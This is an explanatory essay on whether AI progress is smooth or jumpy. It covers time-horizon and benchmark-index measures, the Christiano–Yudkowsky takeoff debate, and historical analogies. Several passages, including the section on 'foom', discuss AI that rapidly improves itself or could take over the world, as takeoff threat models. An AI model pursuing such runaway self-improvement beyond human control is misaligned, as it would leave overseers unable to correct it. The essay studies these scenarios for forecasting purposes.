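# Is progress in AI a smooth trend or a series of contingent jumps? The arguments and the historical record

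## What it means for progress to be smooth, to jump or to change speed

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually start by plotting some measure of progress against time, drawing a line through the past data and extending it into the future. Many of these graphs look regular. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen along a fairly clean curve for decades, and so have the test scores of the best AI systems over the last several years. World output also looks regular, at least over the past century. Forecasters disagree about why. Some think a dependable process produces the regularity, which would make the line a fair guide to the next ten years. Others think a few lucky discoveries and accidents of industry happened to add up to a tidy line and could have added up to a different one.

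### Trends and departures from them

A measure is any quantity that someone can record in the same way at different dates, such as tonnes of steel per year or the share of test questions a program answers correctly. A trend is the line or curve an analyst fits to past values of the measure to predict future ones.

Most quantities in this debate grow by a percentage each year rather than a fixed amount. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and doubles again in the next 23, so on an ordinary axis its curve looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. A logarithmic axis removes this effect because equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at *a* and multiplies by *g* every year, it equals *a* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Its logarithm is log *a* + *t* ×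 log *g*, so constant percentage growth appears on a logarithmic axis as a straight line with slope log *g*. If the line bends upwards, the percentage is rising.

A jump, which some writers call a discontinuity, is a sudden rise above the trend. Because the importance of a 100-point gain may vary greatly between measures, analysts express the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have taken to reach the new value. A change of speed is a lasting change in the slope of the trend, and it can happen with or without a jump. A regime is a long period with one typical growth rate, such as the farming era or the industrial era.

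A hypothetical machine's output doubles every two years and reaches 16 units in 2008. Here are three ways its history might continue.

| Year | Old trend continues | Jump in 2010 | Change of speed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2010 | 32 | 256 | 32 |
| 2012 | 64 | 512 | 128 |
| 2014 | 128 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 2016 | 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

On the old trend the machine would produce 32 units in 2010. With the jump it produces 256, which is eight times as much. That is three doublings, or six years of progress at the earlier rate of one doubling every two years. In general, the size of a jump in years is log(actual value ÷ expected value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor). After 2010 the machine goes back to doubling every two years, so it stays six years ahead of the old trend.

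In the history where only the speed changes, each doubling takes one year from 2010 onward, with no sudden jump. By 2016 both altered histories have reached the same point, and someone who looked only at 2008 and 2016 could not tell them apart. People living through them could, because output reaches 256 units overnight in one history, while in the other it gets there in 2013, after three years of visibly faster growth.

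### Smooth, slow, predictable, inevitable

A smooth curve can be very steep. The machine that changes speed never jumps, yet its output multiplies by 64 in six years.

Smooth curves can also be hard to extrapolate. The standard example is the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as a method reaches its limits. Suppose that two technologies both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000. If both follow the usual mathematical form of the S-curve, they stand at 31.0 and 32.0 after five years, a gap that measurement error would easily hide. After twenty years they stand at about 999 and 91,000. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives this problem as a reason for not fitting S-curves to AI data. When only the left side of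 the curve is available, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Conversely, a series of jumps can be easy to extrapolate if they are equal and evenly spaced, like the steps of a staircase.

"Continuous takeoff", a common label in the AI debate, is a bad name. "Takeoff" means the passage from present AI to AI far more capable than people. The researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slightly weaker system to precede each very powerful one, calls his own view continuous and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's discontinuous. But both men picture a series of separate discoveries, small and frequent for Christiano, rarer and larger for Yudkowsky. They disagree about how closely future progress will resemble past progress, which has little to do with continuity, so "regular" and "irregular" would be better words. An S-curve is irregular in this sense because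 it departs from its past trend when it bends, even though it is continuous. A staircase with equal steps is regular because it keeps repeating the same pattern, despite its jumps.

Whether a trend was inevitable is a separate question from how smooth it was. An outcome is contingent if it depended on particular people, events or accidents and could easily have come much later or not at all. The Moon's distance from the Earth grows smoothly, by about 3.8 centimetres a year, and nobody could have changed that. Rabbits also spread fairly smoothly across Australia, with the front advancing every year, but their spread was contingent. It depended on a landowner named Thomas Austin, who in 1859 released about two dozen rabbits on his estate for hunting. Most earlier releases had led to little spread.

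Jumps also differ in how much they depend on chance. The distance over which two people could hold a conversation increased sharply in 1876 with the telephone. Yet papers for Alexander Graham Bell's design and for a similar one by Elisha Gray reached the US patent office on the same day, so the telephone would very probably have arrived at about that time without Bell. Scholars' ability to read Egyptian hieroglyphs jumped in the 1820s, but this depended on a chance find, the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in Greek and in Egyptian scripts. French soldiers had come across it in 1799, and the next good inscription of this kind, the Decree of Canopus, was not found until 1866.

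A graph therefore cannot show whether a development was inevitable. The curve of rabbit numbers in Australia would look the same whether or not Austin was the only man likely to start the spread. To settle that, a historian has to look at other evidence, such as whether rivals were close behind and how long a substitute would have taken. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) similarly suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle whether AI's recent acceleration is a different kind of progress or only the result of larger budgets.

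### How AI progress gets a number

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. The result depends on compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs), data (the text) and algorithms (the design of the network and the training recipe). Researchers often gauge a better algorithm by how much less compute it needs to reach the same ability. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage produced reasoning models, first released in September 2024, which work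 through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code but, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes, it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A measure made up of checkable tasks may therefore rise faster than ability at other work.

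Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. Any single benchmark makes a poor long-run measure, because the best models reach top marks within one to three years. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them, 41 in the version of mid-2026, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index rests on the assumption that each model has one general capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and that

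expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 more ECI points on one and about 13 on the other. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or compute. Even if two models were tested on different benchmarks, Epoch can compare them through other models that were tested on both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. An ECI of zero has no special meaning.

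The ECI combines many separate components into one number, which loses some information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that no single number captures a model's abilities. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. On benchmarks with plenty of data, though, the formula predicted scores well.

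A time horizon has a unit that people can grasp, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected about 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One task, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Another, making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model the researchers fitted the curve

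chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, one of 110 minutes. The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage. It does not describe how long the model works, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mark what one can safely hand over: horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter.

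Estimates of an individual model's time horizon are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope of the trend is more certain, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy lengthens every model's horizon together. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, while allowing for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend is therefore better suited to detecting a change of speed than to measuring the size of a jump from one model's position above the line. Long tasks are also in short supply. METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was using in May 2026, and it added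 far longer and more open-ended ones that November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress looks like a steady climb in ECI points and exponential growth in hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs differ only in how the axis is stretched, and that neither has a true unit of ability. If progress were measured in minutes of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293) to Opus 4.6 (719) would exceed all the progress in AI before it. A logarithmic axis only partly solves this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed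 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and models that improved at a constant rate would seem to progress faster through the first range. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress avoids some of this problem, because stretching the axis moves both the trend and the new value. Whether progress has changed speed still depends on the axis, since a line that is straight on one axis can bend on another.

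### Three views, and the question of warning

One view is that progress is smooth because many people work on many small improvements, so a slightly worse version of almost any system comes first. If this is right, past trends are a good guide to future progress, and surprises are small.

A rival view is that progress depends on particular discoveries and accidents, and that analysts find the smooth curve only afterwards. On this view, the next decisive idea might come next year or in thirty years, and the curve is little help in guessing which.

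Another view is that growth runs at a steady rate for a long time, and then the rate changes. On this view, extrapolation works well while the rate holds but fails when it changes.

Whether progress is smooth, jumps or changes speed affects how much time governments, companies and the public would have between the first clear signs of very capable AI and its arrival. Suppose the invented machine became dangerous at 256 units. On the old trend, people would have until 2016 and could predict the date. After a change of speed, they would have until 2013, provided they noticed the change. With a jump, they would have no time.

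A change in the speed of AI progress is harder to detect than it sounds. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. People who follow the field closely can misjudge its pace too. Davidson had specialised in the question of whether AI would speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), his November response to METR's findings about the pace of AI research, he wrote that AI was already much better at such research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

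## The case for a smooth trend

The best-known argument for smooth AI progress is based on competition. Many people try to improve whatever is valuable, and a crude version of a new technology is usually possible before a good one. Somebody therefore builds the crude version first, and the good version is only a little better than what already exists. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that slightly weaker systems will have transformed the world before an extremely powerful one exists. The economist Robin Hanson had defended a related position against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in writing in 2021.

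Christiano stated his conclusion as a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so the "slow takeoff" he expects is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. In comments from around the time of the exchange, he gave about a 30 percent chance that the one-year doubling would come without an earlier four-year doubling.

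### Competition

Competition smooths progress because it uses up the easy gains. A programmer working alone may find one trick that makes a useless system work. The leading laboratories have usually found that trick already, so it does little to improve the world's best score. Christiano therefore expects big jumps mainly in small or neglected fields, and expects that valuable fields will usually become crowded.

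Computer Go fits this pattern. From 1980 to 2015 the programs improved by about one stone a year, a stone being the unit of handicap in Go. Individual programmers often led the field. Then the AI company DeepMind put a large team on the problem and produced AlphaGo and several stronger successors. During the exchange Christiano first estimated that the best of them was five or six years ahead of the old trend, then recalculated and said about ten. The jump does not contradict his argument, because so few people had worked on the problem before. But this offers little reassurance, since the same could happen in any field that a rich newcomer has yet to enter.

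During the exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, might flatly refute Christiano's view of present-day AI. He at first took the gain to be between tenfold and a hundredfold, but the best available estimate was that the previous method needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two years before had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published similar results almost at once, so a small team had not left the big laboratory behind. Yudkowsky conceded the point. One benchmark proves little, but a fourfold gain looks less like a jump when compared with the usual yearly gain.

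The weakness of this argument is that a "field" has no fixed boundary. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on balloons and airships. Their flight was a jump in either a neglected field or a fairly crowded one, depending on how the field is defined, and a defender of smooth progress can always choose the definition afterwards. Christiano's best answer to this objection is that he said in advance how crowded the field would be. In 2021 he estimated that work on language models was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and he predicted that any AI able to transform the economy would come from a field with more people and money than language models had then. A decisive breakthrough from a cheap, neglected line of research would be evidence against his view.

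### Crude versions and fixed costs

Christiano's examples of crude beginnings include early cars, solar power and digital computers, all of which took a lot of work to match the older ways of doing the same job. He allows an exception for technologies with a very large fixed cost. Suppose a machine does nothing until someone has spent several percent of a country's yearly output on it, and a less efficient model would be no cheaper to build. Then no crude version comes first, and the machine may be far better than the older technology as soon as it works.

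A canal dug nine-tenths of the way across Panama carries no ships from one ocean to the other, but a railway had made it easier to move goods between the oceans since 1855, almost sixty years before the canal opened. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that if a new technology starts at a high level on some measure that matters, there is nearly always a broader measure on which people were already making progress, and the jump ought to appear there too. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

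Christiano considers the atomic bomb about as large a jump as he finds plausible. The Manhattan Project spent years and, in today's money, tens of billions of dollars before it produced a weapon. But by his rough figures, the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and the project took only a couple of percent of the munitions total. The jump came from the biggest spender in a crowded field, as one would expect from his argument.

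A developer can train a language model with half the compute and get a somewhat worse model, so it can find out whether a method works before paying for a full training run. Christiano argues from this that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much six months earlier and training a weaker one. The argument is persuasive where more money buys a better system, but much less so where progress depends on a missing idea, because an incomplete idea may have no value.

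Human evolution is the hardest case for the premise. Chimpanzee brains closely resemble human ones, but chimpanzees have nothing close to human technology. Christiano answers that natural selection was not optimizing for engineering ability, and that traits often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness and will build a useful system at the chimpanzee level if one is possible. AI Impacts gives the same answer and adds that humans may have succeeded more because of language and the sharing of inventions than because of better individual brains. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities. Christiano's answer does seem to make evolution a poor guide to timing, but it doesn't rule out AI developers coming across a change of that kind.

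### When a newcomer overtakes

Even if a crude version of a new method comes first, the pace of progress can change sharply, because a new method usually starts worse than the old one and improves faster. Suppose an established method scores 64 and gains 5 percent a year, while a newcomer scores 1 and doubles every year. The newcomer takes the lead during the seventh year, and the best available score then goes from growing 5 percent a year to doubling every year.

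| Year | Established method | Newcomer | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 74 | 8 | 74 |
| 6 | 86 | 64 | 86 |
| 7 | 90 | 128 | 128 |
| 8 | 95 | 256 | 256 |

Both methods improve smoothly, but the best available score rises slowly for six years and then begins to double every year, when one method overtakes the other. Someone who had recorded only the best score would have had no warning of this, but records of both methods would have let them predict it years ahead. Christiano says he thinks about deep learning overtaking human workers and older software in the same way.

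His argument is therefore stronger against jumps than against changes of speed. He himself expects progress to speed up once AI takes over the work of improving AI, and he can imagine the doubling time falling from a year to six months and then three.

How much warning there is before a new method overtakes an old one depends on who is watching the new one. Critics in the 2021 discussion objected that a new method attracts little investment while it is still worse, then a lot all at once, as happened when cars displaced horses. Christiano accepts this for small fields, but says that in large ones investors usually put serious money into the new method well before it overtakes the old one.

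A developer can copy a finished program onto many machines at once. This would multiply the effects of a jump in quality, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player, for example, replaces one that was slightly worse and just as easy to copy.

### One part in ten

The closest thing to a quantitative estimate for this view is a guess by Christiano. In the comments on the exchange, a reader suggested that new algorithms often make performance jump. Christiano replied that on problems people care about, something like 10 percent of progress comes from big jumps and 90 percent from fairly smooth improvement.

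He was counting in logarithms. If a method has become a million times more efficient, it has improved by six factors of ten. Jumps would account for 0.6 of those factors, or roughly a fourfold gain, and smaller steps for the other 5.4, or a gain of about 250,000-fold.

The reader's example was sorting. Insertion sort, which takes records one at a time and moves each into its place, needs about 250 billion comparisons on average to sort a million records. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs about 20 million. This difference never showed up as a jump in practice. The 1890 American census already used radix sorting, another efficient method, with a mixture of machines and clerks, and John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, the same year Konrad Zuse wrote down insertion sort. The reader largely conceded that performance changes more smoothly than ideas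 do.

The 10 percent figure is weak evidence. Christiano had not counted cases, and he said his knowledge of algorithms wasn't deep. He also let the size of a "smooth" step depend on how many people were working on the problem, so part of the result follows from the definition. And a small share of progress can still contain the advance that matters most. Critics made the same point about cars, arguing that an investor in horses in 1890 could have been right that most inventions displace nothing and still have missed the one that would displace horses.

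### Straight lines on graphs

Christiano reasons from how people compete. *Straight lines on graphs*, by Joel Becker, describes a belief that many AI researchers have reached by a less theoretical route. Becker's METR colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared AI systems' time horizons across several kinds of task. The horizons differed greatly, and were far shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for some other work, but they grew at strikingly similar rates. Becker starts by assuming that writing quality, research taste and other skills nobody has measured well also improve at about the usual pace, doubling every three to seven months, though he does not think this is literally true.

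If time horizons double at even roughly the same rate across skills, a weakness in today's AI systems is a delay rather than a barrier. Suppose the time horizon is eight hours in one skill and 30 minutes in another. The weaker skill is four doublings behind, or 20 months at five months per doubling. It stays 20 months behind even as the difference in hours grows. The assumption of a shared rate is least secure for skills like research taste, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply.

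According to Becker, people come to trust trend lines in AI through experience, not argument. They start out distrusting the lines, privately guess what AI will do next, and notice that the lines predicted it better. He calls his essay illustrative and does not offer it as evidence, which is fair because people rarely write such guesses down, and those who remember a trend line doing better than they did are the most likely to become believers.

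Becker thinks the trend depends on underlying causes, such as growth in computing power. With Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, he built a simple model of slower growth in the supply of compute. Under its assumptions, important AI milestones could arrive substantially later. He also doubts that better reinforcement learning explains most of the apparent speed-up in METR's measurements around 2024. He starts from a straight-line forecast and thinks anyone who expects something else should explain what would change the trend.

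### Kurzweil's law

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology, like biological evolution, speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He claimed that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it, so the overall trend continues. He forecast that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

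The mathematics behind the law is short. Let *W* be the stock of knowledge about building computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that computing power adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*,

and knowledge grows exponentially. With spending on computing also rising exponentially, the growth rate itself goes up.

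Kurzweil's argument for exponential growth depends on the exponent *p* in the equation d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*^*p*, where *W* is knowledge. He in effect set *p* to one. If *p* is below one, perhaps because the easy discoveries go first, growth falls steadily behind an exponential. If *p* is above one, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth requires *p* to equal exactly one, or an outside input to make up the difference, and the fact that tools help to make tools guarantees neither. In discussing whether AI will rapidly improve itself, AI Impacts makes the related point that such feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

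Kurzweil's best evidence is about computing. He plotted how many calculations per second 1,000 dollars bought across the twentieth century, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The curve rose through two world wars and the Depression. This shows that a trend can outlive the technology that began it, but the evidence covers only one industry, which had customers for every improvement.

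Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, to show that the gaps between them keep shrinking. That chart is much weaker, because people remember recent events in finer detail. He answered the charge that he had picked convenient milestones by combining fifteen lists from different sources. But all of the lists were compiled in recent times, so they may well share the same bias.

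A forecaster can reject the idea that progress follows a law and still extrapolate, because extrapolation requires only that trends usually persist. AI Impacts takes a similar view, judging that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, and it sees no good reason to expect AI to be different.

### Lines chosen in hindsight

The modest claim still faces the objection that enthusiasts find the straight lines afterwards. As a reader reminded Becker, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore complained that people had come to apply "Moore's Law" to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic axis. Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of finding a trend in Go after the fact. Skill at Go can be measured in handicap stones or in Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, and someone free to choose between them can perhaps pick whichever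 makes AlphaGo look less surprising.

Christiano had a good reply in that case. Each of his stones was a fixed number of Elo points, and the trend came from a graph that was public in 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so nobody could have picked it to make AlphaGo look predictable. By his own estimate, though, DeepMind beat that trend by about ten years.

Moore's original forecast passes the same test rather better. In 1965, with only a few years of data, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and it very nearly did. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Both forecasts are called Moore's law, although over ten years from the same starting point, the first gives 32 times as many components as the second.

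## The case for decisive discoveries and accidents

Yudkowsky thinks that people who extend curves mistake a tidy record for knowledge of what produced it, and he offers no rival curve. He also thinks the record looked far less tidy to people at the time. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, he called graphs surface phenomena, less stable than the processes underneath them.

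### Trends picked afterwards

Suppose a forecaster could draw ten reasonable trend lines for a field, and each line independently has a one in four chance of holding for the next decade. Any one line the forecaster picks now will probably fail. But the chance that at least one of the ten holds is 94 percent, so a historian looking back can nearly always find a line that would have worked. Yudkowsky suspects that much of the evidence for smooth progress arises this way. The Go trend was public by 2014, but plotting a trend does not amount to forecasting that it will continue, and Yudkowsky did not recall anyone in AI announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that the Go professionals were about to lose.

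People can extrapolate a trend correctly and still misjudge when human-level AI will arrive. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need about ten trillion operations per second. He extended the trend in computing and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky grants that Moravec got the graph of computing power right. But anyone who used the supercomputer date to predict human-level AI was badly wrong, because Moravec's curve left out progress in algorithms. Christiano replied that 2030, the personal computer date from the same curve, was still a reasonable forecast, even by Yudkowsky's standards.

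The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares on the dangers of AI, applies this objection to present systems. Its page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, can follow such a line. But nobody can tell in advance what perplexity corresponds to a given level of skill at chess, let alone to the ability to kill everyone.

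Christiano replies that extrapolation has done far better than other ways of forecasting. He also thinks the charge of hindsight applies to both sides, since a person can just as easily collect surprises after they happen and claim to have expected them. He pressed Yudkowsky for predictions, and they eventually found one on which they differed. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky 16 percent, to an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

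Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard that summer, solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky came out slightly ahead. He had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one. The medal is also poor evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Neither man had a count of how often trend lines drawn in advance hold.

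### The last missing piece

The case for smooth progress assumes that before anyone builds a powerful technology, somebody builds a slightly worse version. Yudkowsky accepts that this usually happens, but denies that the slightly worse version has only slightly less effect. His favourite example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost the same but could not sustain one.

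In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. A 0.2 percent difference in *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes, can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. The reaction changes by a factor of *k*^*n* after *n* generations, so after 10,000 generations it has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size if *k* is 0.999, and grown about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001.

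Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may have thresholds like this one, so a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 percent of the ability. He also gives the business examples that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was carrying a tenth as many transactions, and that he knows of no company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

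Christiano agrees that single projects often work this way. A neural network may fail to learn until someone adds batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between its layers in a workable range. But he says the leading projects already have the known techniques, so the best available system rarely improves so abruptly. This is a good answer when other people already know the missing technique, but it is less convincing when nobody does, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

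A technology that crosses a threshold may also not be useful right away. The Chicago reactor first ran at only about half a watt. As Cotra summarised Christiano's position, big ideas arrive while the product is still bad, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and a long period of routine improvement makes it good. Yudkowsky replies that a developer who found the missing idea could quickly put a hundred times more compute behind it. The aeroplane may be a poor guide to how long routine improvement would take in AI, because AI developers already own large data centres, while the Wright brothers had no aircraft industry ready to adopt their design.

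The disagreement is clearest on "foom", Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself at a runaway pace. Christiano imagines measuring how long each AI system would need to foom without human help, and guessed that this time halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so the two-year system would arrive about thirteen years before the two-hour one and finish long before the two-hour one existed. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system comes first, but doubts that it clearly has the head start of more than two years it would need to finish first.

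Cotra pointed out that the time is infinite for a system too weak to improve itself at all. Christiano expects the first finite time to be long and later ones to shorten gradually, while Yudkowsky expects the first to be short. Nobody could check this in 2021, because both men agreed that the time for GPT-3, then the leading language model, was infinite.

### Gradual brains, sudden power

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear plants. Christiano's main reply is that natural selection was not selecting for technological ability, but this does not explain what changed in the brain.

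Yudkowsky doubts that brain size alone explains human intelligence. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and a bigger brain would have been a smaller relative burden for large dinosaurs. If size were enough, such animals should have reached human-level intelligence first, so he infers that human ancestors had a better brain design to enlarge. Christiano thinks size, or more of the changes already under way in primates, accounts for most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Brain growth had been accelerating in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals. The two disagreed less about the biology than they had expected, because Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the important design changes came before the human and chimpanzee lines split.

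They still disagreed about what an observer could have foreseen. Yudkowsky thinks that someone reasoning from trends 20,000 years ago would have seen apes with small axes, limited by the food around them, and dismissed the idea of a Moon landing. Christiano thinks the same observer would have noticed human culture speeding up and expected enormous change within tens of thousands of years. Both could be right, since the observer could have inferred from the acceleration that something large was coming without knowing what it would be.

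Yudkowsky expects a similar gap between ability and effect in AI, partly because of regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes far longer, and a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless. He expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI can bypass such obstacles completely. Christiano and Cotra answered that much of the economy, including chipmaking, manufacturing and software, is easier to change. If they are right, AI should have large, visible effects in those industries well before it can do everything.

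### The argument from contingency

Someone could accept all of Christiano's replies and still distrust the curve. Progress need not leap to depend on accidents. The case can be set out in steps, with the evidence that each one needs:

1. A curve records results and not causes. This needs examples of similar curves with different causes behind them.
2. A few discoveries supply much of the result. This needs a breakdown of progress by discovery, with an estimate of how much would disappear without each one.
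3. The dates of those discoveries depend on particular people, funding and tools. This needs histories of the rivals and the possible substitutes.
4. So the curve's past regularity does not guarantee its future.

The claim about curves and causes is the easiest to defend. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who joined a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, made it more specific. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people can, without enormous compute. Whether it exists is a fact about the world, and Bensinger questioned what a history of low-impact innovations could reveal about it. Such a history suggests that big innovations are rare, but it is weak evidence about any particular one.

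The importance of a few discoveries depends on how large their gains are. If a measure grows fourfold every year, losing a discovery worth a fourfold gain sets progress back one year, and losing one worth a thousandfold gain sets it back about five. Christiano guesses that only a tenth of progress comes from big jumps, which counts against the premise that a few discoveries are decisive, although a discovery can matter a great deal while its effects spread gradually. Published estimates of the shares of algorithmic progress are better evidence than his guess.

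Simply deleting a discovery from the record exaggerates its importance, because people would have kept improving what they had. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Christiano guessed in 2021 that an LSTM with continued small fixes would be only about threefold behind. On the fourfold-a-year trend, even this famous invention would then amount to less than a year of progress. If the gap widens as models grow, his figure is too low for the largest ones.

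The claim about dates is the hardest to establish, because it concerns things that did not happen. Historians disagree about whether Britain's industrialisation depended on local accidents, and there is a similar dispute about AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that revived interest in neural networks and ran on two graphics chips. A discovery can also depend on a tool without depending on a particular person. If cheap graphics chips made AlexNet possible, several groups with those chips may have been able to build something like it, and the accident would be in the history of the chips.

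This conclusion gives a forecaster little reason for concern, because no past regularity guarantees a future one, whatever caused it. To show that the curve is a poor guide, the argument must also establish that the delays are long and the discoveries too few for early and late arrivals to cancel out. This is its weakest point, since a forecaster can accept that every discovery was an accident and still trust the overall trend.

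### Ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI again depends on new ideas. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent history into an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers.

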